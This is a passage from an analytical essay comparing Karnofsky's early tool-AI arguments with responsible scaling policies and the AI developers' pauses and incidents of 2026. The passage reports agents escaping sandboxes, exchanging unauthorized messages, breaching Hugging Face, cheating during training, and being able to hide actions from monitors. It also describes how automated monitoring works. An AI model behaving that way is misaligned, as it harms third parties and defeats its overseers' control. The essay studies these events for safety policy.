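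Anthropic will also make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Both promises to delay require knowledge about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the old one. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

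### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a long post on the day it appeared, writing for himself and not for Anthropic. He had started pressing for the change in February 2025, a month after he joined the company and two months after the last of his Carnegie papers. Many supporters accepted the new policy with regret, but he said he was excited about it, though sad about the politics.

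He thought a company should not commit in advance to pausing alone. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look deluded, while competitors close behind would take advantage of it and find it easier to recruit and raise money. In 2012 he had answered worries about a race by calling for measures to stop reckless developers. In 2026, with no such measures in place, he thought the race gave a careful developer reason to keep its options open. He could still imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause to sound the alarm, but he had very little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance.

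The zone of ambiguity was central to his argument. In 2023 he and METR had imagined that a company would at some point discover its models were dangerous and could then show governments the evidence. From experience with ASL-3, he concluded that a company might spend years unable to prove either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. A company that stopped at the beginning of that period would have no convincing evidence to show governments.

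His other main argument was about honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since a pause or slowdown would follow. He wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

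The problem can be put as a simple rule. Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that a declaration would prevent if it has, and *D* the cost of declaring. A company that weighs these against each other will declare when *q* × *H* is greater than *D*, which means when

*q* > *D* / *H*.

Suppose *H* is 100. If *D*, the loss from declaring, is 5, the company will declare once it is more than 5% sure. If declaring means a pause that raises *D* to 80, the company will wait until it is more than 80% sure, and the staff who estimate *q* will know how much it could lose because of their answer. Lowering *D* removes much of that pressure. But if *D* is low because little follows from a declaration, the declaration will also prevent less harm, so *H* falls too. Karnofsky's reform makes the assessment more trustworthy partly because the assessment can no longer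 stop anything. He hoped that embarrassment, annoyed managers and outside comparison would be enough to get safeguards built.

He also insisted that nobody should have regarded the first policy as permanent. His December 2024 paper supports him, because he had argued there for publishing early and revising often. He said he would have wanted a far less ambitious policy had he known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. But if he expected to loosen the policy later, outsiders had reason to discount its strictest terms from the start, and few seem to have known that.

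### The charge of a broken promise

Critics had no objection to Anthropic adjusting its tests and safeguards as it learned, but they had expected it to keep the principle that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. One critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise, some when choosing their careers. Several thought the policy had never been a commitment, because the company could change it whenever it found stopping unwise.

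Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself to the policy. He guessed that there was some truth in the stories about promises, but said he had seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. On whether Anthropic could change the policy at will, he pointed out that this revision had taken about a year of hard work. That shows the policy had some force inside the company, but it is less reassuring to people outside, who had no say in the revision.

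Critics also accused Karnofsky of contradicting himself. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he had hoped for wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and in the 2024 paper he had defined an if-then commitment as including delay if the safeguards weren't ready. He replied that in both he had expected the commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a core aim. He had also written about escape clauses. One critic accepted this defence of Karnofsky's own statements, but not of his colleagues'.

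The texts largely support Karnofsky about the purpose, since in 2024 he had warned against relying on voluntary commitments. But his definition would have led readers to expect companies to delay in most cases and use an escape clause only rarely, whereas version 3.0 makes delay the exception. He has acknowledged part of this change in his position. He now thinks METR's original escape clause, under which a company would have to announce that its own work was no longer safe, rested on overestimates of both the tests and the political will.

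Some critics thought Anthropic shared the blame for the lack of political will. They argued that if competition was forcing it to give up measures it considered necessary, it should say loudly that the world ought to slow down. Some also pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to make. Karnofsky agreed in his post that the companies could not be left to handle the matter alone, and thought the new policy made this clear to regulators. A defender added that a company could prepare the way for regulation by publishing the risks and training outside reviewers.

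Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it finds high risk and defends going ahead will not have the same effect. They were less worried about losing the commitment than others were because they had never thought a pause likely. Their greater concern was that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

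They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or admit that it would not pause and offer something else. They preferred the third. This is reasonable if those were the only options, but they also suggested ways to strengthen the third, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level. Neither would have required a competitor's cooperation. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it had explained why no company could solve the problem alone.

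### The first threshold declared under the new rules

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new types of weapons. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it cut material from a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed the group of employees entitled to the full text from nearly all staff to at least 200 people.

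Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' output might not double the rate of discovery. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, it grows by *g*² at double the pace. In Anthropic's example, it grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

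The July change excluded cases in which AI only restores an earlier pace of progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is not speeding up. Under the change, the pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The reasoning is sound if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but the change made the threshold harder to cross when the company was already close to it.

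How close Anthropic was to the threshold became clear in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by that date, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

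Later data were also inconclusive. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold of 2 was well inside the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

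Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drove the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

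On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned sale of shares. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement, and notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them.

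Karnofsky can cite this as a case in which Anthropic declared a high threshold met before it had conclusive proof. He had said the company would find this easier once such a declaration no longer led to a pause. But it is only one case, and Anthropic had other reasons for the declaration. Its progress had accelerated, an outside reviewer had just said that it might have passed the threshold, and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk.

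The declaration had modest practical consequences. It put into effect Anthropic's plans for logs, security research, alignment tests and better red teams. It was less clear whether it also made outside review compulsory. Unless the Trust asks for a review, the requirement depends on a particular model being highly capable, and Anthropic's finding was about its pace of progress. The appendix on competitors would require a delay only if Anthropic's own safeguards fell short and it had either clear evidence that no competitor was close or strong evidence that every close competitor could make a strong safety argument. According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if a model crossed the equivalent threshold, unless Anthropic used the escape clause. In its filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

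## The 2011 and 2012 predictions against the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky and Tallinn were mostly arguing about AGI, and people still disagree about whether any system of 2026 counts as AGI. But both based their forecasts on general beliefs about how software works and what its developers are tempted to do, and existing systems are a fair test of those beliefs. "Failed" here means that events through November 2026 contradicted a claim, even if a later AGI might turn out differently.

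| Claim | Who made it, and when | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will by default report, not act | Karnofsky, June 2011 and May 2012 | Failed |
| People will not connect an AI to act until they are very confident that this is safe | Karnofsky, June 2011 | Failed |
| Competition will push developers to cut the time an AI spends waiting for people | Tallinn, May 2011 | Borne out |
| Learning by trial and error will not produce general intelligence | Karnofsky, May 2011 | Mixed |
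| Developers will make AI "intelligent" and "Friendly" together | Karnofsky, May 2012 | Failed |
| AI tools will do the safety research and make the early theory moot | Karnofsky, June 2011 and May 2012 | Undecided |
| The idea of Friendly and Unfriendly goals will prove irrelevant | Karnofsky, May 2012 | Mixed |
| Developers will use early AI to build later AI | Tallinn, May 2011 | Borne out |

Several of these verdicts depend on the same fact, that companies now build agents, so simply counting them would exaggerate how much better Tallinn did.

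### From answering to acting

In June 2011 Karnofsky wrote that "the right default expectation" for AGI was a program that reports its results. For some years this looked like a good forecast, because the first widely used language models answered questions in a chat window and a person decided what to do with the answers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company planned to supervise Astra, a new model that can work on a task for a long time. Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions, and stop it if something looks unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may then have to review the action before Astra continues. Astra acts unless something stops it, whereas Karnofsky's tool did nothing until a person had read its report.

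AI systems still serve in an advisory role. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, staff said they used the company's models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But an assistant that writes and runs code does more than Google Maps, and Karnofsky had expected the most advanced systems to stay in the advisory role by default.

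His claim about confidence fared worse. He wrote to Tallinn on 22 June 2011 that software acts only after people connect it to something, and that they don't do this until they are ["very confident in the safety of doing so"]().

The tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026 are a good check on this.

OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit security flaws by running them with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

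Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI to form their own view. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unsanctioned exchange.

OpenAI presumably thought its sandboxes were adequate, but it had earlier evidence that they might not be. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on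 the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

A better defence is that companies take more care with products than with tests. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But Karnofsky made no exception for tests, and an agent that escapes from one can do real damage.

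Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real systems after internet access was mistakenly left open in an outside testing environment. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If developers were very confident each time, their confidence was a weak safeguard.

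The July incident also bears on a question that Tallinn had asked in 2011, about what a powerful system might do if somebody gave it a really hard problem. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, of which its models had never solved 198, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, since

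(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working. The incident supports Tallinn's suspicion that a task can be dangerous just because it is too hard. It doesn't show that a pure tool would break out, because Tallinn worried about a machine that only calculates an answer, and these agents had permission to run code.

### Cutting out the wait

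OpenAI's current monitoring fits Tallinn's prediction that competing developers would cut the time their machines wait for people. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity throughout its work and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.

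People thus respond to alarms instead of approving each step. A company would want this because approving each step takes many people. If 1,200 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs ten seconds to check an action, checking them all takes 200 people working without a break. OpenAI's automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, but it doesn't make every agent wait.

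This alone does not show that competition is the cause, since customers would prefer faster software even from a monopoly. Anthropic was more explicit about competition in its IPO filing, where it warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Tallinn's claim has held up well, although people still set the direction of research and can stop an agent.

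### Trial and error without a model of the world

Karnofsky doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence without a simulation of the whole real world, so he expected people to formalize intelligence first and write most of the algorithm themselves.

Developers found a way to train models without simulating the world. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, which gives it broad knowledge without any experience of the world. It then practises many separate tasks through reinforcement learning. OpenAI runs some of this training in sandboxes, where a model might edit a set of slides and receive a reward for the result. That task requires simulating only a computer with the slides on it.

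Karnofsky's main reason for his claim was wrong, because developers have built systems that work across a wide range of subjects without first working out what general intelligence consists of. He can still point out that trial and error did not produce these systems alone, since the models started from what people had written. Whether his literal claim holds depends on whether the systems of 2026 count as general intelligence.

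Developers have also had trouble finding out what the systems learned. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat, such as by searching for hidden files, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the security tests. The programmers Karnofsky imagined would have written the method themselves and could have looked for the fault in their own code.

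### Whether good behaviour comes with intelligence

In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that Friendliness might be "naturally and subtly baked in" to a successful AGI, because programmers tend to call software intelligent when it does what they want. This is partly right, since a model that ignored its users' requests would be a poor product, and companies train their models on people's judgments of what is helpful.

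But the companies now measure ability and good behaviour separately, and the results can differ widely. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never tried. It also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

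So a more capable model can behave better, but OpenAI had worked specifically on this behaviour, and the improvement may not last. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

A clean test result also says less about thousands of agents than about one. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of attempting something forbidden. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 will try is

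1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

A tester would need nearly 3,000 clean results to be 95% sure that the rate was below 0.1%. That figure assumes the results are independent, but in July the agents shared what they found.

AI systems could also understand what people wanted without doing it. During the July incident, one agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and weighed this against the goal of solving its task. The intrusion then grew. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on its models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic expects some of the work of monitoring and correcting models to get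 harder as they advance, so it wants alignment to mature faster than capabilities, which suggests that the two do not automatically improve together.

### AI tools and the early theory

Karnofsky expected researchers with powerful AI tools to redo the Institute's work quickly and go far beyond it. On 21 June 2011 he gave the example of a "philosopher AI" that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level. He also imagined an AI for psychology and the social sciences that might show that Friendliness theory would have almost no effect on the people who eventually built AGI.

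AI does a good deal of safety work in 2026, though of a more practical kind. OpenAI uses models to search for jailbreaks and to monitor other models. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and another flaw in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

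This work is useful, but Karnofsky had different research in mind. An agent that finds a hole in a sandbox helps to improve a restraint, while the Institute wanted to know which goals would make restraints unnecessary. The automated checks can also miss problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

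Karnofsky also thought the tools would probably arrive and change work on AI safety before anyone had to deal with a dangerous agent. Instead, the same generation of models is both helping to find security flaws and causing security incidents. Future models could still make the early theory obsolete, so his claim remains undecided, but developers already face the danger without the help of AI that is better than humans at philosophy.

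Karnofsky's prediction that the Institute's central idea would prove irrelevant is harder to score, because it had two parts and they had different outcomes. He has been right so far about the theory itself, which has had little visible role. OpenAI describes its approach as a combination of monitoring, alignment training and security measures, none of which depends on proving, before a system runs, that its goals are safe.

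But he had given a probability of over 90% to something broader, that the *contrast* between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Companies now use the word "alignment", and they delay products because of it. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, shows how much depends on the reading. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better:

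| Reading of the prediction | Outcome so far | Score for a forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's theory is irrelevant | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The contrast between good and bad goals is irrelevant | 0 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. Karnofsky's wording fits the second reading better, but much of his 2012 argument was about the theory.

### AI in its own development

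Tallinn wrote on 17 May 2011 that it would be valuable to use early versions of an AGI as tools in its own development. He compared this to how developers use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, to compile the compiler itself. In June he added that he expected a long process of repeated improvement, as in other complex software projects, rather than a single algorithm that somebody types in and runs.

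This describes the leading companies of 2026 fairly well. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence, but its central estimate that progress had become about 1.9 times as fast is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. Still, the result surprised people who study the subject. The blogger thezvi points out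 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. The pace without AI would then have been about 1.2, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. In informal polls, however, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress.

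Both numbers could still be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a fraction *p* of the work by 12 times makes the whole 1.6 times as fast if

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/12) = 1.6,

which gives a *p* of about 41%. The remaining 59% would include whatever AI does not speed up, such as waiting for long training runs.

Karnofsky deserves some credit for expecting people to work in tandem with their AI tools rather than leave a program to rewrite itself. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Tallinn was right that AI would help to build AI, but nobody has yet shown that it can build AI without people.

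Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to create later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

If-then commitments were supposed to make companies slow down before anything went wrong. The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

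Anthropic took a different position at first. It said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later it disclosed that it had already paused some of its work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. The main pauses of the year had different causes:

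| When | What the company held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development, and its release | A threshold written beforehand |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both the incident and the evidence about Astra |
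| Summer | Anthropic: outside hacking tests, and several weeks of riskier training | Incidents |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Another escape from a restricted environment |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers |
| Disclosed in October | Anthropic: more than a month of pretraining, the first stage of building a model | Fear that somebody would steal the weights |
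| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision by management |

Astra shows that a written threshold can slow a company down before it has proof of danger. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, and confirmed 25 days later that the model had reached the Critical level. The framework made OpenAI strengthen its protections but let the company decide when they were sufficient, and OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release.

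Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not given that designation to the research model that was mainly responsible. A company can't use a threshold for hacking ability to identify which of its less capable models will ignore their instructions. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework and said it would revise the document.

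Incidents gave managers evidence that was hard to dispute, which tests often could not. Karnofsky had worried that a company would look deluded if it paused without proof that its models were dangerous. After July, OpenAI did not have to argue that an escape was possible, but another company had to suffer the break-in first.

Anthropic's November delay fits neither pattern. The company had declared its threshold for automated research met 20 days earlier, but version 3.0 of its policy had removed the general duty to pause. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. In the same essay, he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model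 over safety concerns*). The 14-day wait is closer to such a rule than the delay is, because any new frontier model triggers it, whether or not the company is worried about that model.

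## Whether the two proposals are one line of thought

The pauses of 2026 held back companies. In 2012 Karnofsky had wanted to hold back the AI itself, by having programmers build it to report its plans instead of carrying them out. Neither restraint depends on the AI having the right goals, and he argued for both, so the later proposal could pass for a more mature version of the earlier one. But they differ on most practical points:

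| | Tool AI, 2012 | If-then commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the restraint | The AI, which reports but doesn't act | The developer, and through it users and thieves |
| Default | People review whatever the AI proposes | Development and release go ahead |
| What changes the default | Trials show that a step of review is no longer needed | Tests show that a model is near a capability threshold |
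| Who decides | The people who build and use the AI | The company at first, later auditors and regulators too |
| Part played by the AI's goals | None, because a tool should not have any | Little for the weapons thresholds, more for automated research |
| Source of feedback | Using the AI and gradually trusting it with more | Tests, attempts to break the safeguards, and revisions of the policy |
| If a rival does not comply | Unspecified "security measures" stop people from launching unsafe agents | An escape clause may free the company, until regulation covers everyone |

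### The reversal of the default

Under the 2012 proposal, the AI would start with almost no freedom to act, and people would give it more as trials showed that this was safe. In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, the developer starts with almost complete freedom and loses some when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Karnofsky considered this an advantage because costly safeguards would not delay models without that ability.

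The default matters little when tests give a clear answer, but it decides the outcome when they don't. Suppose that 100 new models include 10 dangerous ones, and that testing them gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Test result | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 50 | 1 |
| Unclear | 40 | 6 |
| Clearly dangerous | 0 | 3 |

A developer who waits for clear evidence of safety releases 51 models, one of them dangerous, and holds back 40 harmless ones. A developer who stops only for clear evidence of danger releases 97, seven of them dangerous, and holds back no harmless ones. The two developers disagree only about the 46 unclear models, but Karnofsky concluded from his time at Anthropic that a company may spend years with such models.

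The 2012 objection put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to give the AI more autonomy, whereas a simple if-then rule puts it on whoever wants to stop. The evidence for stopping also has to come from tests run by a company that would rather not find any danger. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a LessWrong commentary, objects that the name itself implies that a company can scale responsibly and should normally continue. It also supports amending METR's definition to refer to the abilities a developer *claims* to be prepared to handle, rather than those it "is prepared to handle".

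Karnofsky wanted companies to act when tests suggested that a threshold was near, rather than follow the simple rule. In Anthropic's decision of May 2025, uncertainty counted in favour of caution, as it had in the 2012 objection. But before Anthropic had to apply the same reasoning to safeguards it could not put in place, it withdrew its promise to stop.

The burden of proof may also be impossible to meet. Anthropic's first policy said that some of its higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, and that this was "generally not possible today". A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a LessWrong discussion, thought that good safety cases based on understanding a model's inner workings were quite unlikely within five years, so requiring them would be close to a ban. If so, whether development continues depends largely on who has to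 prove what.

Karnofsky did not face this choice in 2012. He thought people could enjoy most of the benefits of a very capable tool while they slowly learned whether an agent was safe, so they would lose little by waiting. A company that holds back a whole model gets no benefit from it in the meantime. The 2012 proposal was also more permissive in one respect. It limited what an AI was allowed to do but set no general limit on how capable it could become, so a developer could have followed it while building ever more powerful tools.

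The reversal may reflect what Karnofsky thought he could get more than what he wanted. In October 2023 he said he would choose a global pause, which would have put the burden of proof back on the developer. Responsible scaling policies were his compromise with people who would not accept a pause.

### What the later texts owe to the earlier ones

Karnofsky did not say in print that the 2024 proposal grew out of the 2012 one. His Carnegie Endowment paper doesn't mention the 2012 post or tool AI in its main text or its 46 notes, and his October 2023 essay doesn't mention them either. In the Carnegie paper, he wrote that there had been "little discussion" of ideas like if-then commitments before late 2023, and he cited a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues as early work on testing models for extreme risks.

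This omission is weak evidence, because Karnofsky was writing for people who had never heard of if-then commitments, and an old dispute on LessWrong would not have helped them. He might have left it out even if it had shaped his thinking.

The credit that other people received is better evidence. Karnofsky described his part as collaborating with METR to define responsible scaling policies and make a public case for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to METR's work in 2023. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials, and the phrase "if-then" came from the paper by Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues.

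Some of the same people took part in both debates. Amodei joined the 2011 call on which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed tools, and twelve years later he ran the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy. He knew the tool argument, but there is no sign that he used it in designing the policy. The word "tripwire" also appears in both debates, but in 2011 it was Tallinn who used it, and he meant something else by it.

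There is good evidence that Karnofsky wrote both proposals, but little evidence that they share an idea. The 2024 proposal has several sources, and none of its documented parts comes from the tool design. It is still possible that Karnofsky was right in 2012 and that others reached similar conclusions on their own.

### The case for vindication

Karnofsky's most fundamental objection in 2012 was to the Institute's method, and it did not depend on tool AI being the answer. He called the Institute's plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", made with no experiment beforehand. His advice, apart from the Google Maps design, was to build systems that people can test, learn from them, and be slow to trust them with more.

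Institutions have broadly followed that advice. Under the frameworks that Karnofsky described in 2024, companies assess what a model can do and what would stop someone from misusing or stealing it. None of the frameworks requires proof that a model's goals are good before an ordinary release. Companies test safeguards by paying people to attack them, and they change their policies when something proves impractical. Developers have so far had many attempts, rather than the single one the Institute expected, and they have used what they learned from each generation of models to test and protect the next.

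Other passages in the 2012 post support this reading. Karnofsky wrote that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the Institute's best-known supporters, seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions rather than on Friendliness, and he agreed with what he had seen Kurzweil say on the subject. He also complained that the Institute had no clear measures by which others could judge it, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website. In 2024 he valued if-then commitments partly because they would give test designers a definite goal and help companies plan when each safeguard had to be ready.

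On this view, tool AI was only a poor example of a sound general idea. Karnofsky was wrong about which software people would build but right that they would make progress through experiments, specific safeguards and institutions that check one another.

But the Institute could have predicted much the same thing. It wanted a theory of safe goals because it feared that developers would go ahead without one. They did, which supports Karnofsky's forecast that the theory would have little influence, but doesn't show that they can safely do without it. They could do so only if the tests and safeguards kept working on AI much more capable than its developers, and in 2026 these failed several times on less capable systems. Companies also didn't need a critique of the Institute to adopt experiments, which are the normal way to develop software.

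### The case for a change of meaning

Karnofsky's main example in 2024 was an AI that could advise a novice on making a biological weapon. This AI is a tool, because it answers questions in a chat program, a person decides what to do with the answers, and it needs no goals of its own. It could meet every condition of the 2012 design, but the 2024 commitment would bar its developer from releasing it without strong safeguards.

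Conversely, an agent that buys plane tickets or edits a company's software without asking anybody would break the 2012 rule, but under the 2024 commitment its developer could release it immediately if it stayed below the capability thresholds. A system can easily pass one test and fail the other, because the 2012 rule depends on whether the system acts or only reports, and the 2024 commitment depends on whether its abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands.

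Both proposals are forms of restraint, but they also guard against different dangers. A tool AI was supposed to be safe because it had no reason to deceive its user. The 2024 safeguards mostly assume that the AI is docile and that the danger comes from a malicious user or a thief, so they would be needed even if the Institute's theory had succeeded in making AIs do exactly what their users wanted.

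Even the reasoning changed. In 2012 Karnofsky argued that AI was like other software, whose programmers decide what it will do. In 2023 Amodei justified responsible scaling by arguing that AI was very different from other products. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. He argued that companies had to keep testing because nobody could foresee which abilities would emerge. If he is right, programmers have much less control than the tool design required.

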